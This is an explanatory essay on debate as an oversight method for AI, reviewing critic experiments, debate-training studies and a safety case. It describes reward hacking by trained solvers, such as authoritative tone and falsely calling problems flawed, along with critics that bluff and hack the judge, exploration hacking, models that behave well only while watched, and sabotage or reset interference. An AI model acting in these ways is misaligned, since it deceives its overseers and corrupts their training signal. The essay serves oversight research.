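### When a critic gives the judge something to use

Elasky and colleagues tried to predict which model judges would benefit from a critic. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The critic is free to agree, so it isn't trying to win by finding fault. They compared this with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic. The judge sees the whole problem in both cases.

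The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-2, all with solutions a computer can check. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for the verdict "incorrect" is the harmonic mean of the share of such verdicts that are right and the share of incorrect solutions that the judge catches. Macro-F1 averages this score with the same score for "correct". If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 43%.

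| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge checks for itself: consultancy | Judge checks for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
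| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the first falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, while in the other two it was about as good. The result depended on this difference between critic and judge. Whether a model was better at checking solutions than at solving problems didn't predict the result, because every model was better at checking.

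The last two columns come from a review of judges' reasoning on verdicts they got right. Where debate helped, the judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves. In the other two pairs, they did this less often after a critic had responded. They summarised the two models' disagreement, while the more successful judges checked whether the criticism was right.

Debate helped judges mostly by reducing the share of incorrect solutions they accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making them reject many more correct ones. An oracle's judge needs this kind of help. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first message, and judges who read further rebuttals reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, a second independent consultant didn't produce the same gain, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from extra text alone.

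Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. The two conditions, a better critic and a judge that checks, were also both missing in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In the pairs where debate helped, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own, so developers could have got about the same accuracy by skipping the judge and using the critic's answers. A judge is worth having if the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment didn't reward critics for misleading anyone.

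### Why people gained and most models didn't

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Human judges knew little about the topics and started near 50%, while the unprompted models started between 68% and 93%. The researchers also suspect that the gap in ability between debater and judge can't be too small or too large, though they didn't vary it directly.

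Starting accuracy may explain even more than this. Across the three debate groups, 35% of the people who started with the wrong answer changed to the right one, and 16% of those who started with the right answer changed to the wrong one. If judges who started out 85% right, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, switched at the same rates, they would gain 5.3 points (0.35 × 15) and lose 13.6 (0.16 × 85). That is a net loss of about 8 points, compared with the 6 that Claude Sonnet 4 lost. At these rates, any group that started above about 69% would lose accuracy.

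People who know a subject well are probably harder to talk out of a correct answer, so this calculation isn't a forecast. But it shows that people could improve while models don't, even if both evaluate arguments equally well. The models also differ from each other. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 30 wrong answers and lost 2 of its 168 right ones, which is better than people did on both counts. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 5 of its 28 wrong answers and lost 17 of its 162 right ones. Even after those losses, it was right far more often than the people were.

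A useful judge therefore has to abandon wrong answers when the opposing argument is good and keep right ones when it merely sounds good. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that checking claims independently helps a model do both. People in Carro and colleagues' experiment couldn't look anything up, so they had to rely on the debaters, who could make things up.

### What accuracy on two choices leaves out

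In most of these debates, the judge chooses between two statements and knows that exactly one is true. An oracle's judge has no such guarantee, because both answers to an open question may be wrong. A judge who has only practised picking a winner may never consider this. Elasky and colleagues avoid the problem by asking whether a single solution is correct, but their solutions are programs and puzzle grids that a computer can check. Carro and colleagues use questions with short factual answers, which they wrote themselves and no outside expert verified. Neither experiment tests obfuscated arguments.

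Modest accuracy might still be enough for training. If the true statement wins 59% of the time, a debater that defends it gets more reward on average than one that defends the false statement, and training over many debates can reinforce defending the true one. This assumes the judges' errors don't depend on what the debater says. An accuracy of 59% is also much lower than the 90% standard that OpenAI's researchers set for their human debates in 2019.

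High average accuracy might not be enough, however. The researchers wrote the false statements in these experiments in advance, and no debater searched for the falsehood most likely to persuade a particular judge. Carro and colleagues point out that their results describe average performance, not the worst case that a determined debater could produce. Their data may include an example of that worst case. When the judges were people who already held the wrong general belief, the false statement won 56% of the debates, so a model rewarded for winning would do better by telling those judges what they already believed.

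## What happens when models are trained to win the verdict

The debaters in these tests were fixed models, so the results of earlier debates didn't change how they argued. In debate training, every batch of verdicts changes the model. Over a long training run, the model could learn to be right more often or learn what fools its particular judge, and developers can't use tests with fixed models to predict which will happen.

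Only a few groups have published results from training debaters. Some measure how often the judge's verdict is right, and others measure how often the model's own answer is right. The accuracy of the model's own answers matters more for an oracle, because people will normally use them without holding a debate.

### Debaters that learned to quote more

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first training run that made a judge more accurate. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. One copy argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one. The judge saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

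At each of its turns, the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers played out the debate from both. Write r₁ and r₂ for the judge's average final confidence in the model's side after each version. Training then pushed the model to prefer the first version with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

If the first version left the judge 70% confident and the second 50%, the target was about 80%.

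The researchers rewarded the model only for winning debates. By the end of training, it won an estimated 67% of debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% at the start, and the judge's accuracy had risen by 4 percentage points. The researchers also trained consultants, which argue without an opponent. The judge came to side with the consultants about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but its accuracy didn't improve.

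The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had at the start of training. The consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in their second speech repeated ones from the first. A different judge, not used in training, largely agreed with the original judge about which versions of the debater were most convincing (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for the consultants, so they had probably learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge used in training.

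The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading, side by side, two opposed consultants who never saw each other's arguments. Rebuttals therefore added little, and most of the benefit came from seeing a case for both answers. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the model had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment can't show whether debate training makes a model answer correctly.

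### A solver that chooses its own answer

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study that does test this. It uses the solver-and-critic game described earlier, in which the solver's reward is r, its share of the judge's votes, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. The solver can give any answer to a mathematics problem, and the judge decides only whether the final answer is correct.

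The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout. The model being trained played both solver and critic, and was in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is larger than the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them alone. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises its training.

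Both players could reason privately before writing anything the judge would see. The critic's visible text had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward for going over.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with two other ways of training the solver. In one, the judge read the solution without any criticism. In the other, the solver earned reward for matching an answer key, which gives a rough ceiling on what training on a judge's verdicts could achieve. In the two conditions with a judge, the researchers used the key only to measure accuracy.

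Developers would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate after training, so Kenton and colleagues don't require the critic to be honest. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, and they would accept lies from it if that made the solver's answers more correct.

### Accuracy at its peak, and afterwards

These are the highest accuracies on problems that the researchers had kept out of training:

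| Source of the solver's reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate therefore closed

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the key. This percentage is much less certain than it looks. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, the share would be 23%, and the ceiling comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they note that this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

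The two-point gain is modest and inexact, and it matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, but with a critic, its accuracy stayed near the peak for much of the run.

The researchers found the peaks by checking accuracy against the answer key. On a question with no key, developers would see only the rising reward and probably train past the peak. In that case, a method that stays accurate as training continues is more useful than one with a slightly higher peak, because developers don't have to guess when to stop.

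To see whether the solver was fooling the judge, the researchers tracked how well the verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. In an invented example, a solver gets 70 of 100 answers right both early and late in training, but learns to make its wrong answers convincing:

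| Stage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Solver's average reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Late | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.92 | 0.29 |

The solver's reward rises by a third although it has learned no mathematics. In the real runs, the correlation fell steadily with the judge alone but stayed stable for much longer with a critic. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this stability also explains the higher peak, because the solver could keep learning mathematics for longer before persuasion brought more reward, but they haven't established the cause.

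Debate took more training to reach its peak. Only half of each batch trained the solver, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable.

### What the solver learned from each kind of reward

Without a critic, the solver learned to write in an authoritative tone, to declare problems flawed and to add misleading remarks about the evaluation. One such trick appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them when training was 60% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver mostly didn't learn these tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed.

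The solver's reward on new problems stayed closer to its reward on the training problems when it was trained on the judge's verdicts than when it was trained on the answer key. This may be because a trick that fools the judge can work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical technique works only on some. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver began to fool the judge sooner. They warn that a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach the solver a trick that it then uses on the rest.

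OpenAI's designers had worried that debaters might keep forgetting and relearning how to expose lies. Kenton and colleagues checked for such cycles by pairing solvers and critics from slightly different stages of the same run. The solver improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear sign of cycling.

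### A judge that can't work the problem out

The standard judge could solve many of the problems itself, and an oracle may not have a judge that capable. In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to under fifty words. They also tried letting the solver answer the critic before the verdict.

The weakened judge performed best when it was given the solution, the criticism and the rebuttal, worse without the rebuttal, and worst without a critic. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, it nearly matched the accuracy the standard judge had achieved with a critic alone. The rebuttal made no difference to the standard judge, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found in their tests without training.

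Even with a rebuttal, the weakened judge was less accurate than the standard judge, but its accuracy declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline matters more than the level. A judge that makes many mistakes from the start slows the solver's learning, but if its mistakes become more frequent, it has begun to reward something other than good answers.

The debates were poor. In front of the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented mistakes, misreported what the solver had written and used emphatic formatting. The judge was easily swayed when the solver couldn't reply. Given the chance to respond, the solver used accusations and emphasis too. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal, so the extra round seems to have helped.

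### Players with instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, sometimes revealing the instruction to the judge. But wrong answers earned less reward, and the solver gradually stopped following the instruction. Its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in the ordinary runs, with or without a critic, and again fell less afterward with a critic.

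They then told the critic to mislead the weakened judge as well. The solver still reached roughly its usual peak, but the critic never stopped inventing errors, and the verdicts were less accurate. This difference between the players makes sense because the solver loses reward for wrong answers, while the critic loses nothing for inventing an error if the judge believes it.

Good instructions also had only a temporary effect. By default, the researchers told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved like a critic told to make the strongest case against every solution.

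These runs are encouraging evidence about models given bad instructions, but much weaker evidence about models with bad goals. A model that already had the goal of misleading people might give right answers in training and keep that goal. Kenton and colleagues call the prompted version a relatively mild test. In their post about the study, they add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win, which they expect of models that aren't yet misaligned enough to collude when training begins.

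### Simpler remedies that failed

Using a critic to protect a judge takes a lot of resources, so the researchers tried methods that needed fewer. They first showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to recognise. But the solver learned to fool the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness.

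They also asked the solver to write short, numbered steps for the judge to check one by one. With this format, accuracy peaked lower and then fell further. The researchers speculate that following the format left the solver less able to do the mathematics.

Two variations on debate did no better than the judge alone in preliminary runs. One allowed draws, and the other used a critic that didn't learn. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver.

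### When the critic wins too easily

The first debate runs had no word limit. The critic's messages grew much longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy collapsed. Here the critic was the one hacking the judge, and Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this unless developers restrict the players.

A critic can hurt the solver's training even if the solver itself never learns to cheat. Suppose that 70% of answers are right. What the solver learns depends on how much more reward it gets for a right answer than for a wrong one:

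| What the critic has learned | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Extra reward for being right | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find real mistakes | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 81% |
| A trick that often works | 30% | 5% | 0.25 | 50% |
| A trick that nearly always works | 1% | 1% | 0 | 30% |

In these invented figures, the solver in the last row earns the same whatever it answers, so it has no reason to be right.

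The critic has an advantage because it can read the solution and choose the objection most likely to work, while the solver has to write a solution that survives any objection. Kenton and colleagues see some value in this, since the solver has to be overwhelmingly convincing. But it also lets a critic with an effective trick use it every time.

Limits of up to 150 words fixed the balance well enough for the main experiment. At 150 words, the critic still became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable. The critic also complained about ambiguous wording in the problems, which occasionally won it a few votes.

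The limit also has a drawback, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain to a weaker judge. Training rewards wrong answers that survive criticism, so a solver could learn to make those errors. On competition problems, the limit helped more than it hurt. For a long program or a medical question, developers would have to work out again how much a critic needs to write and how much it can write before it starts to persuade the judge by sheer length.

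### Teaching a critic to convince the judge of the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising early, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability. They kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key.

The critic learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was right when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The model could often tell right answers from wrong ones but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

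The critic's job here is harder than in ordinary debate, because it must defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones. Still, a critic that can gain votes quickly with a bluff and only slowly with an accurate explanation will learn to bluff, which weakens the hope that the truth will win once a capable model argues for it.

### Another run, with a worse judge and better answers

At about the same time, another team trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems, with a different mix of results. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The team used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge, and an easier set of problems. The solver did better with a critic than without one, though not as well as with an answer key. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions,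 because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solver, then attacked in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The second row of the invented table shows how the solver can keep improving even as the judge's verdicts get much worse, because right answers still earn more reward than wrong ones. The correlation that Kenton and colleagues tracked is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself determine what the solver learns.

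Several differences between the experiments could explain why one critic got out of hand and the other mostly didn't:

- The other team's critic could write up to 768 tokens, several hundred words, against at most 150 words in the DeepMind runs.
- Its weaker judge was a much smaller model than the debaters. With a copy of the debaters' own model as judge, the same problem appeared more slowly.
- Its solver could already answer most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues think this led the team to restrict the solver's reasoning, so some of the later gain may have come from coping with the restriction.

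The word limit is the most likely explanation, because Kenton and colleagues saw their own critic take over when they ran without it. Speaking last can't fully explain the result, since the critic also spoke last in their main experiment. It is harder to say why accuracy collapsed in their unrestricted runs but rose in the other team's. The other team's solver improved even without a critic, so that team's runs may have ended before accuracy would start to fall. Those runs also used only one random seed, so a repeat could turn out differently.

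In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to play prover-estimator debate, and it settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. The model may have been too small to play such a complicated game, although Guan and Hou argue that size isn't the only reason for the failure.

### Whether the critic needs training at all

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, questioned in 2026 whether training the critic adds anything. It imitated training by selection. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the combinations. To imitate a solver under pressure to win, the researchers drew n solutions at random, with replacement, and kept the one with the highest score. Among N solutions ranked from worst to best,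 the one in position k is then chosen with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% when n = 1. Selecting the critiques that hurt the solver most puts pressure on the critic in the same way. The researchers could therefore raise or lower the pressure on either player without training anything.

The experiments used 28 programming tasks, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Without a critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval made the programs less accurate but raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic helped overall, and on the programs and proofs it reduced the damage from fooling the judge. But selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones. Adding a rebuttal helped on programs and puzzles but hurt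 on proofs, and selecting the best rebuttals added almost nothing.

Extra text alone doesn't explain the gains on programs and puzzles, because debate still helped more than giving the solver a thinking budget as long as the whole debate. On the proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

These results seem to conflict with the DeepMind runs in which a fixed critic was no better than none. One reason may be that selection can only pick from answers a model already writes, while training can lead the solver to write very different ones. If the critic never changes, the solver also has time to learn which mistakes the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that a better critic might start to matter only once the solver has learned to beat the ordinary one.

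Selection also works on one problem at a time, so it can't reveal a trick that the solver learns on one problem and uses on all the others. Kenton and colleagues found that such tricks spread easily. The debaters also had no private reasoning, and critics sometimes raised several false objections before finding the real flaw. By then the judge had reason to doubt them.

The DeepMind runs with fixed critics were preliminary, and the paper gives few details about how good those critics were. The selection experiment was so small that it could have missed a modest benefit from better critiques, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. For now, using an untrained critic looks like a sensible first step, and it takes less compute than training two players. Nobody has properly tested whether an untrained critic still protects the judge late in a long run. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its method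 with full training runs.

All these experiments used problems with known answers, which developers relied on to notice when the game had gone wrong. Without an answer key, they could still see that a critic was winning almost every debate, but they couldn't tell from its wins alone whether it was bluffing or the solutions were bad. For tasks that have no key, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and checking the results with a more capable judge that isn't used in training. This check could expose tricks that work only on the smaller judge, but would miss any that work on both.

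## What a correct verdict does not guarantee

Suppose debate training works as its designers hoped, so that true answers beat false ones before the judge and the trained model gets nearly every training question right. Developers have still only seen how the model answers when its reward depends on the answers. They don't know why it gave those answers, so they can't be sure it will keep answering well when its circumstances change.

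### A good reward and a model with good aims

A reward changes which answers a model tends to give, but it doesn't determine the model's goal in giving them. Three models could each answer 100,000 training questions correctly for different reasons. The truthful model tries to give true answers. The competitive model tries to win the verdict and has found that true answers win it. The patient model has some unrelated goal and tells the truth because developers would retrain a model that scored badly. All three earn the same reward on every question, so more training on such questions wouldn't favour the truthful one.

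The training record is still useful. If later questions come from the same source and the model treats them the same way, 100,000 correct answers in a row show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.003%. But the competitive model will answer falsely when a judge firmly believes something false, and the patient model will do so when it concludes that nobody is checking. If neither situation came up in training, the record won't show that either model would do this.

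Outer alignment means that the reward favours the behaviour people want, and inner alignment means that the trained model aims at that behaviour. Hubinger said that his own recursive design didn't work because it didn't guarantee inner alignment.

A well-chosen question can sometimes tell two models apart. Erasure events on questions like the bank run would expose a forecaster that looks for self-fulfilling answers. It is harder to catch a model that behaves well only while it believes it is in training, because it will usually believe this during training. Developers can use honeypots, situations in which the model seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved, but these work only if the model can't distinguish them from real opportunities.

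### Limiting the damage without proving the aims

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) tries to avoid having to settle what a model is aiming at. A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. The sketch, from the alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on a debate-trained system.

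In the sketch, an AI company uses the system internally for AI research, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. One copy is an oracle that helps researchers brainstorm, set priorities and design studies. It can't run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. Another copy is an agent in an offline datacentre. Researchers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre.

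The developer has to defend four claims, in this order:

1. Training has brought the model close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where both players nearly always use their best strategies.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time, ε.
3. The error rate stays below ε while people use the system.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

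Each claim depends on others, and the support for them varies a great deal:

| Claim | What it depends on | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Play is close to equilibrium | Models with realistic computing power can play that well | Theorem |
| | Training has stopped improving the players | Measurements during training |
| | The players aren't holding back | Nothing yet |
| Wrong answers are rare | One debate gives the same result as examining every argument | Theorem, for stable arguments |
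| | Real research arguments are stable | Nothing yet |
| | People judge the final claims without large systematic errors | Experiments, with mixed results |
| The error rate doesn't rise | Developers keep training the system, and do it properly | Checks on how they set it up |
| Rare errors do little harm | Sabotage takes more bad actions than the system can get away with | Expert threat modelling and a calculation |

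The theorems come from prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a month after the sketch. They don't show that ordinary training will find the equilibrium. UK AISI offers only weak evidence that it will. It cites an efficient method for games in which one player commits first and which are small enough to write out as a table. A debate between language models is much too large for that. The models may also have learned things, from many examples, that they can't easily turn into arguments.

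The biggest gap is that debaters may hold back. If a debater never tries a strong counterargument, training can't reinforce it. A model could therefore prevent training from reinforcing certain behaviour by avoiding that behaviour, which is called exploration hacking. One proposed test uses an older model that developers trust. If the new model wins 70% of its debates, but the best of 100 arguments sampled from the older model would win 80%, the new model is missing reward it should be able to get, perhaps deliberately. UK AISI lists several ideas like this but says nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee. It also says its reason for treating exploration hacking as the main obstacle is "mostly a hunch".

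With a guarantee of this kind, developers wouldn't have to define scheming or find it inside the model. They would only have to show that the model gets nearly all the available reward, which is a clearer problem. But the guarantee is only as good as the reward. If the judge is biased, a model that gets all the available reward will exploit that bias.

Neither the theorem for prover-estimator debate nor the later one from Li and colleagues shows how many real research questions have stable arguments. This gap matters more for usefulness than for safety, because prover-estimator debate gives no answer when an argument is unstable.

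*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique published in 2026, objects that safety cases for AI alignment take their name from industries such as aviation and defence but don't follow enough of those industries' practice. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce harms and hazards, while alignment safety cases mostly justify a system after its developers have built it. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it specifies the deployment in advance and relies on measures that continue during use. However, it works through only one of the three dangers it identifies for the agent, false research papers, and leaves malicious code and escape from the datacentre to further arguments.

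### Why training continues and some errors are acceptable

The patient model could play perfectly until training ended, so in the sketch training never ends. Debates evaluate every answer and action during use, on questions such as "Is this answer true?", and developers regularly retrain the model on the results. A model that began to lie after deployment would lose reward for it, just as it would have during initial training. The model's aims then matter less, because training can correct bad behaviour after it appears.

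But this means some bad behaviour will get through before the next round of training. Christiano had already described when that is tolerable, in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than retraining takes. A wrong suggestion about how to speed up an experiment usually meets this definition, but an irreversible transfer of control doesn't.

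To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, each has a 1% chance of being bad, and sabotaging the research takes 30 bad actions. The agent then averages 10 bad actions per run, and if the errors are independent, the chance of reaching 30 is about one in five million.

A dishonest agent's errors wouldn't be independent, though. An agent could have an average error rate of 1% by behaving perfectly in 99 runs and taking only bad actions in the hundredth. Developers therefore need to limit errors within each run as well as on average. UK AISI assumes that a model will use each error to do as much harm as it can, and resets the datacentre so that errors can't accumulate from one run to the next. It acknowledges that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they share the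 same model.

As an extra check on the finished paper, developers train a version of the model to assess it, hold several debates about it, and use the paper only if it passes every one. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each of five independent debates, it would pass all five about once in 3,000 attempts. A true paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass all five only 77% of the time. But five debates would protect people no better than one if the paper exploited a bias that affected every debate.

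UK AISI worked out this argument for the agent and says the oracle needs a separate one. An oracle does harm through the people who read its answers. It might persuade researchers to give it more access, offer misleading advice, or leave them so dependent on it that their own work gets worse. The oracle has no equivalent of the agent's reset, because resetting a computer doesn't change what a researcher has come to believe.

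In high-stakes settings, where a few errors can do great harm, retraining comes too late. One idea is to debate possible actions before the system takes any of them. UK AISI hasn't worked this out, and says that even the low-stakes argument isn't very strong with current techniques.

### Errors that judges make every time

Retraining corrects only the mistakes that the debates expose. Random misjudgments tend to average out over a long training run because a debater can't plan around them, but it can learn to rely on systematic errors. Carro and colleagues cite a paper on judge hacking by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), which they say shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win debates that repeatedly split a question into parts.

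Splitting a question into simple claims can let a small weakness in human judgment decide the answer. Suppose a dispute could end on any of 1,000 simple claims, and people consistently misjudge 10 of them. They would misjudge a randomly chosen claim only 1% of the time. But a dishonest debater can build an argument whose only false steps are among those 10, and people will then approve every step they check.

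Earlier tests may make judges look better than they are. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed research that seemed to show simple oversight methods working. According to the paper's 2026 abstract, they found that human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a debate that tolerates some human errors. It assumes that people misjudge at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may overwrite the human verdict on any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would hold up whichever questions people misjudged, within that limit.

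For example, if there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite 10 verdicts. If Alice has 60 supporting studies and needs 40, she still wins. If her whole case depends on one measurement, Bob overwrites the verdict on it and she loses, even if the measurement is sound.

Bob's list of overwritten questions would be too long to write down, so the protocol uses a saved copy of him, as cross-examination does. The copy decides, for any question, whether Bob would overwrite the verdict, and the judge tests it on random questions to check that it stays within the limit. But the copy has to know how it would treat every question before the debate begins, which may be unrealistic.

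It also matters which questions count toward the limit. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally face, while trained debaters keep leading them to the other 1%. Developers can see which questions come up in debates, but they still have to assume people answer nearly all of those correctly.

A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. One reply was to compare ordinary verdicts with those of larger, more expert teams given more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly. That would set ε by what still allows progress, which may not be what safety requires. The commenter also worried that a small share of all questions could include everything relevant to one topic. For instance, 1% of a million questions is 10,000, which might cover every question about a particular drug, and Alice could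 then never win a debate about it.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that varied juries could help. If three judges each misjudge 1% of claims, and their errors are unrelated, a majority misjudges only about 0.03%. Out of 100,000 possible claims, about 30 would fool the majority, compared with 1,000 for a single judge. Those 30 are harder for a debater to find, but a debater who finds one can keep using it. The judges' errors may also be related. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that juries of AI judges from different model families did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. However, Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped mixed panels and not uniform ones.

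In training, a model usually stands in for the human judge, which could introduce another systematic error. The model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. The judge model doesn't need to be smarter than a person, so UK AISI hopes to rule this out by showing that it isn't capable of such deception. It is an open question whether this will work for more capable judge models.

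### Questions with no answer key

UK AISI leaves value judgments out of its safety case, and expects people to have fewer moral and emotional biases about AI research than about other subjects. But the oracle helps researchers set priorities, and what research is worth doing depends partly on what people care about. People would constantly ask a general-use oracle questions that depend on values.

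Some questions lack an answer key only because nobody can observe the answer. If a company asks whether to publish a new method now or in a year, it will see the results of only the choice it makes. One choice may still be better, so the advice can be right or wrong in the ordinary sense. Questions of value are harder, because two people could agree on every consequence of a bus plan and still disagree about whether faster journeys for most passengers justify worse service for a poor district. Questions of taste, such as which of two essays is better, raise the same difficulty.

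One view is that the quality of an answer in such cases is whatever an idealised judge would conclude it to be, given all the relevant facts, unlimited time and the best arguments on every side. Christiano's phrase "enlightened judgment" suggests something like this. Approval and quality can still differ, because real judges are hurried and poorly informed. A councillor might approve the bus plan, learn that it would leave a village without a way to reach the hospital, and decide that she had been wrong by her own standards. This view explains her mistake without requiring any facts about value beyond what she would think on reflection. Developers can also work toward this ideal by giving judges more time, facts and opposing arguments.

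It is hard to decide what counts as ideal. A judge who gives more weight to whichever side they hear first could reach either of two stable conclusions, depending on the order. Different people might also reflect forever and still disagree. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list plural and contested values as a separate obstacle from biased judgment. Developers can try to remove a bias, but people might still disagree even if every bias were removed.

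The other view is that an answer can be better or worse regardless of what any judge would conclude. Educated people defended slavery for centuries after hearing arguments against it, and it seems natural to say they were wrong, not merely that they should have reflected longer. Someone who defines quality by an ideal judge can reply that those people weren't ideal. But if "ideal" means following a fixed procedure, the procedure might still lead to a terrible conclusion. If it means following whatever procedure leads to the right conclusion, then the definition is circular, because it relies on what is right to define the ideal judge.

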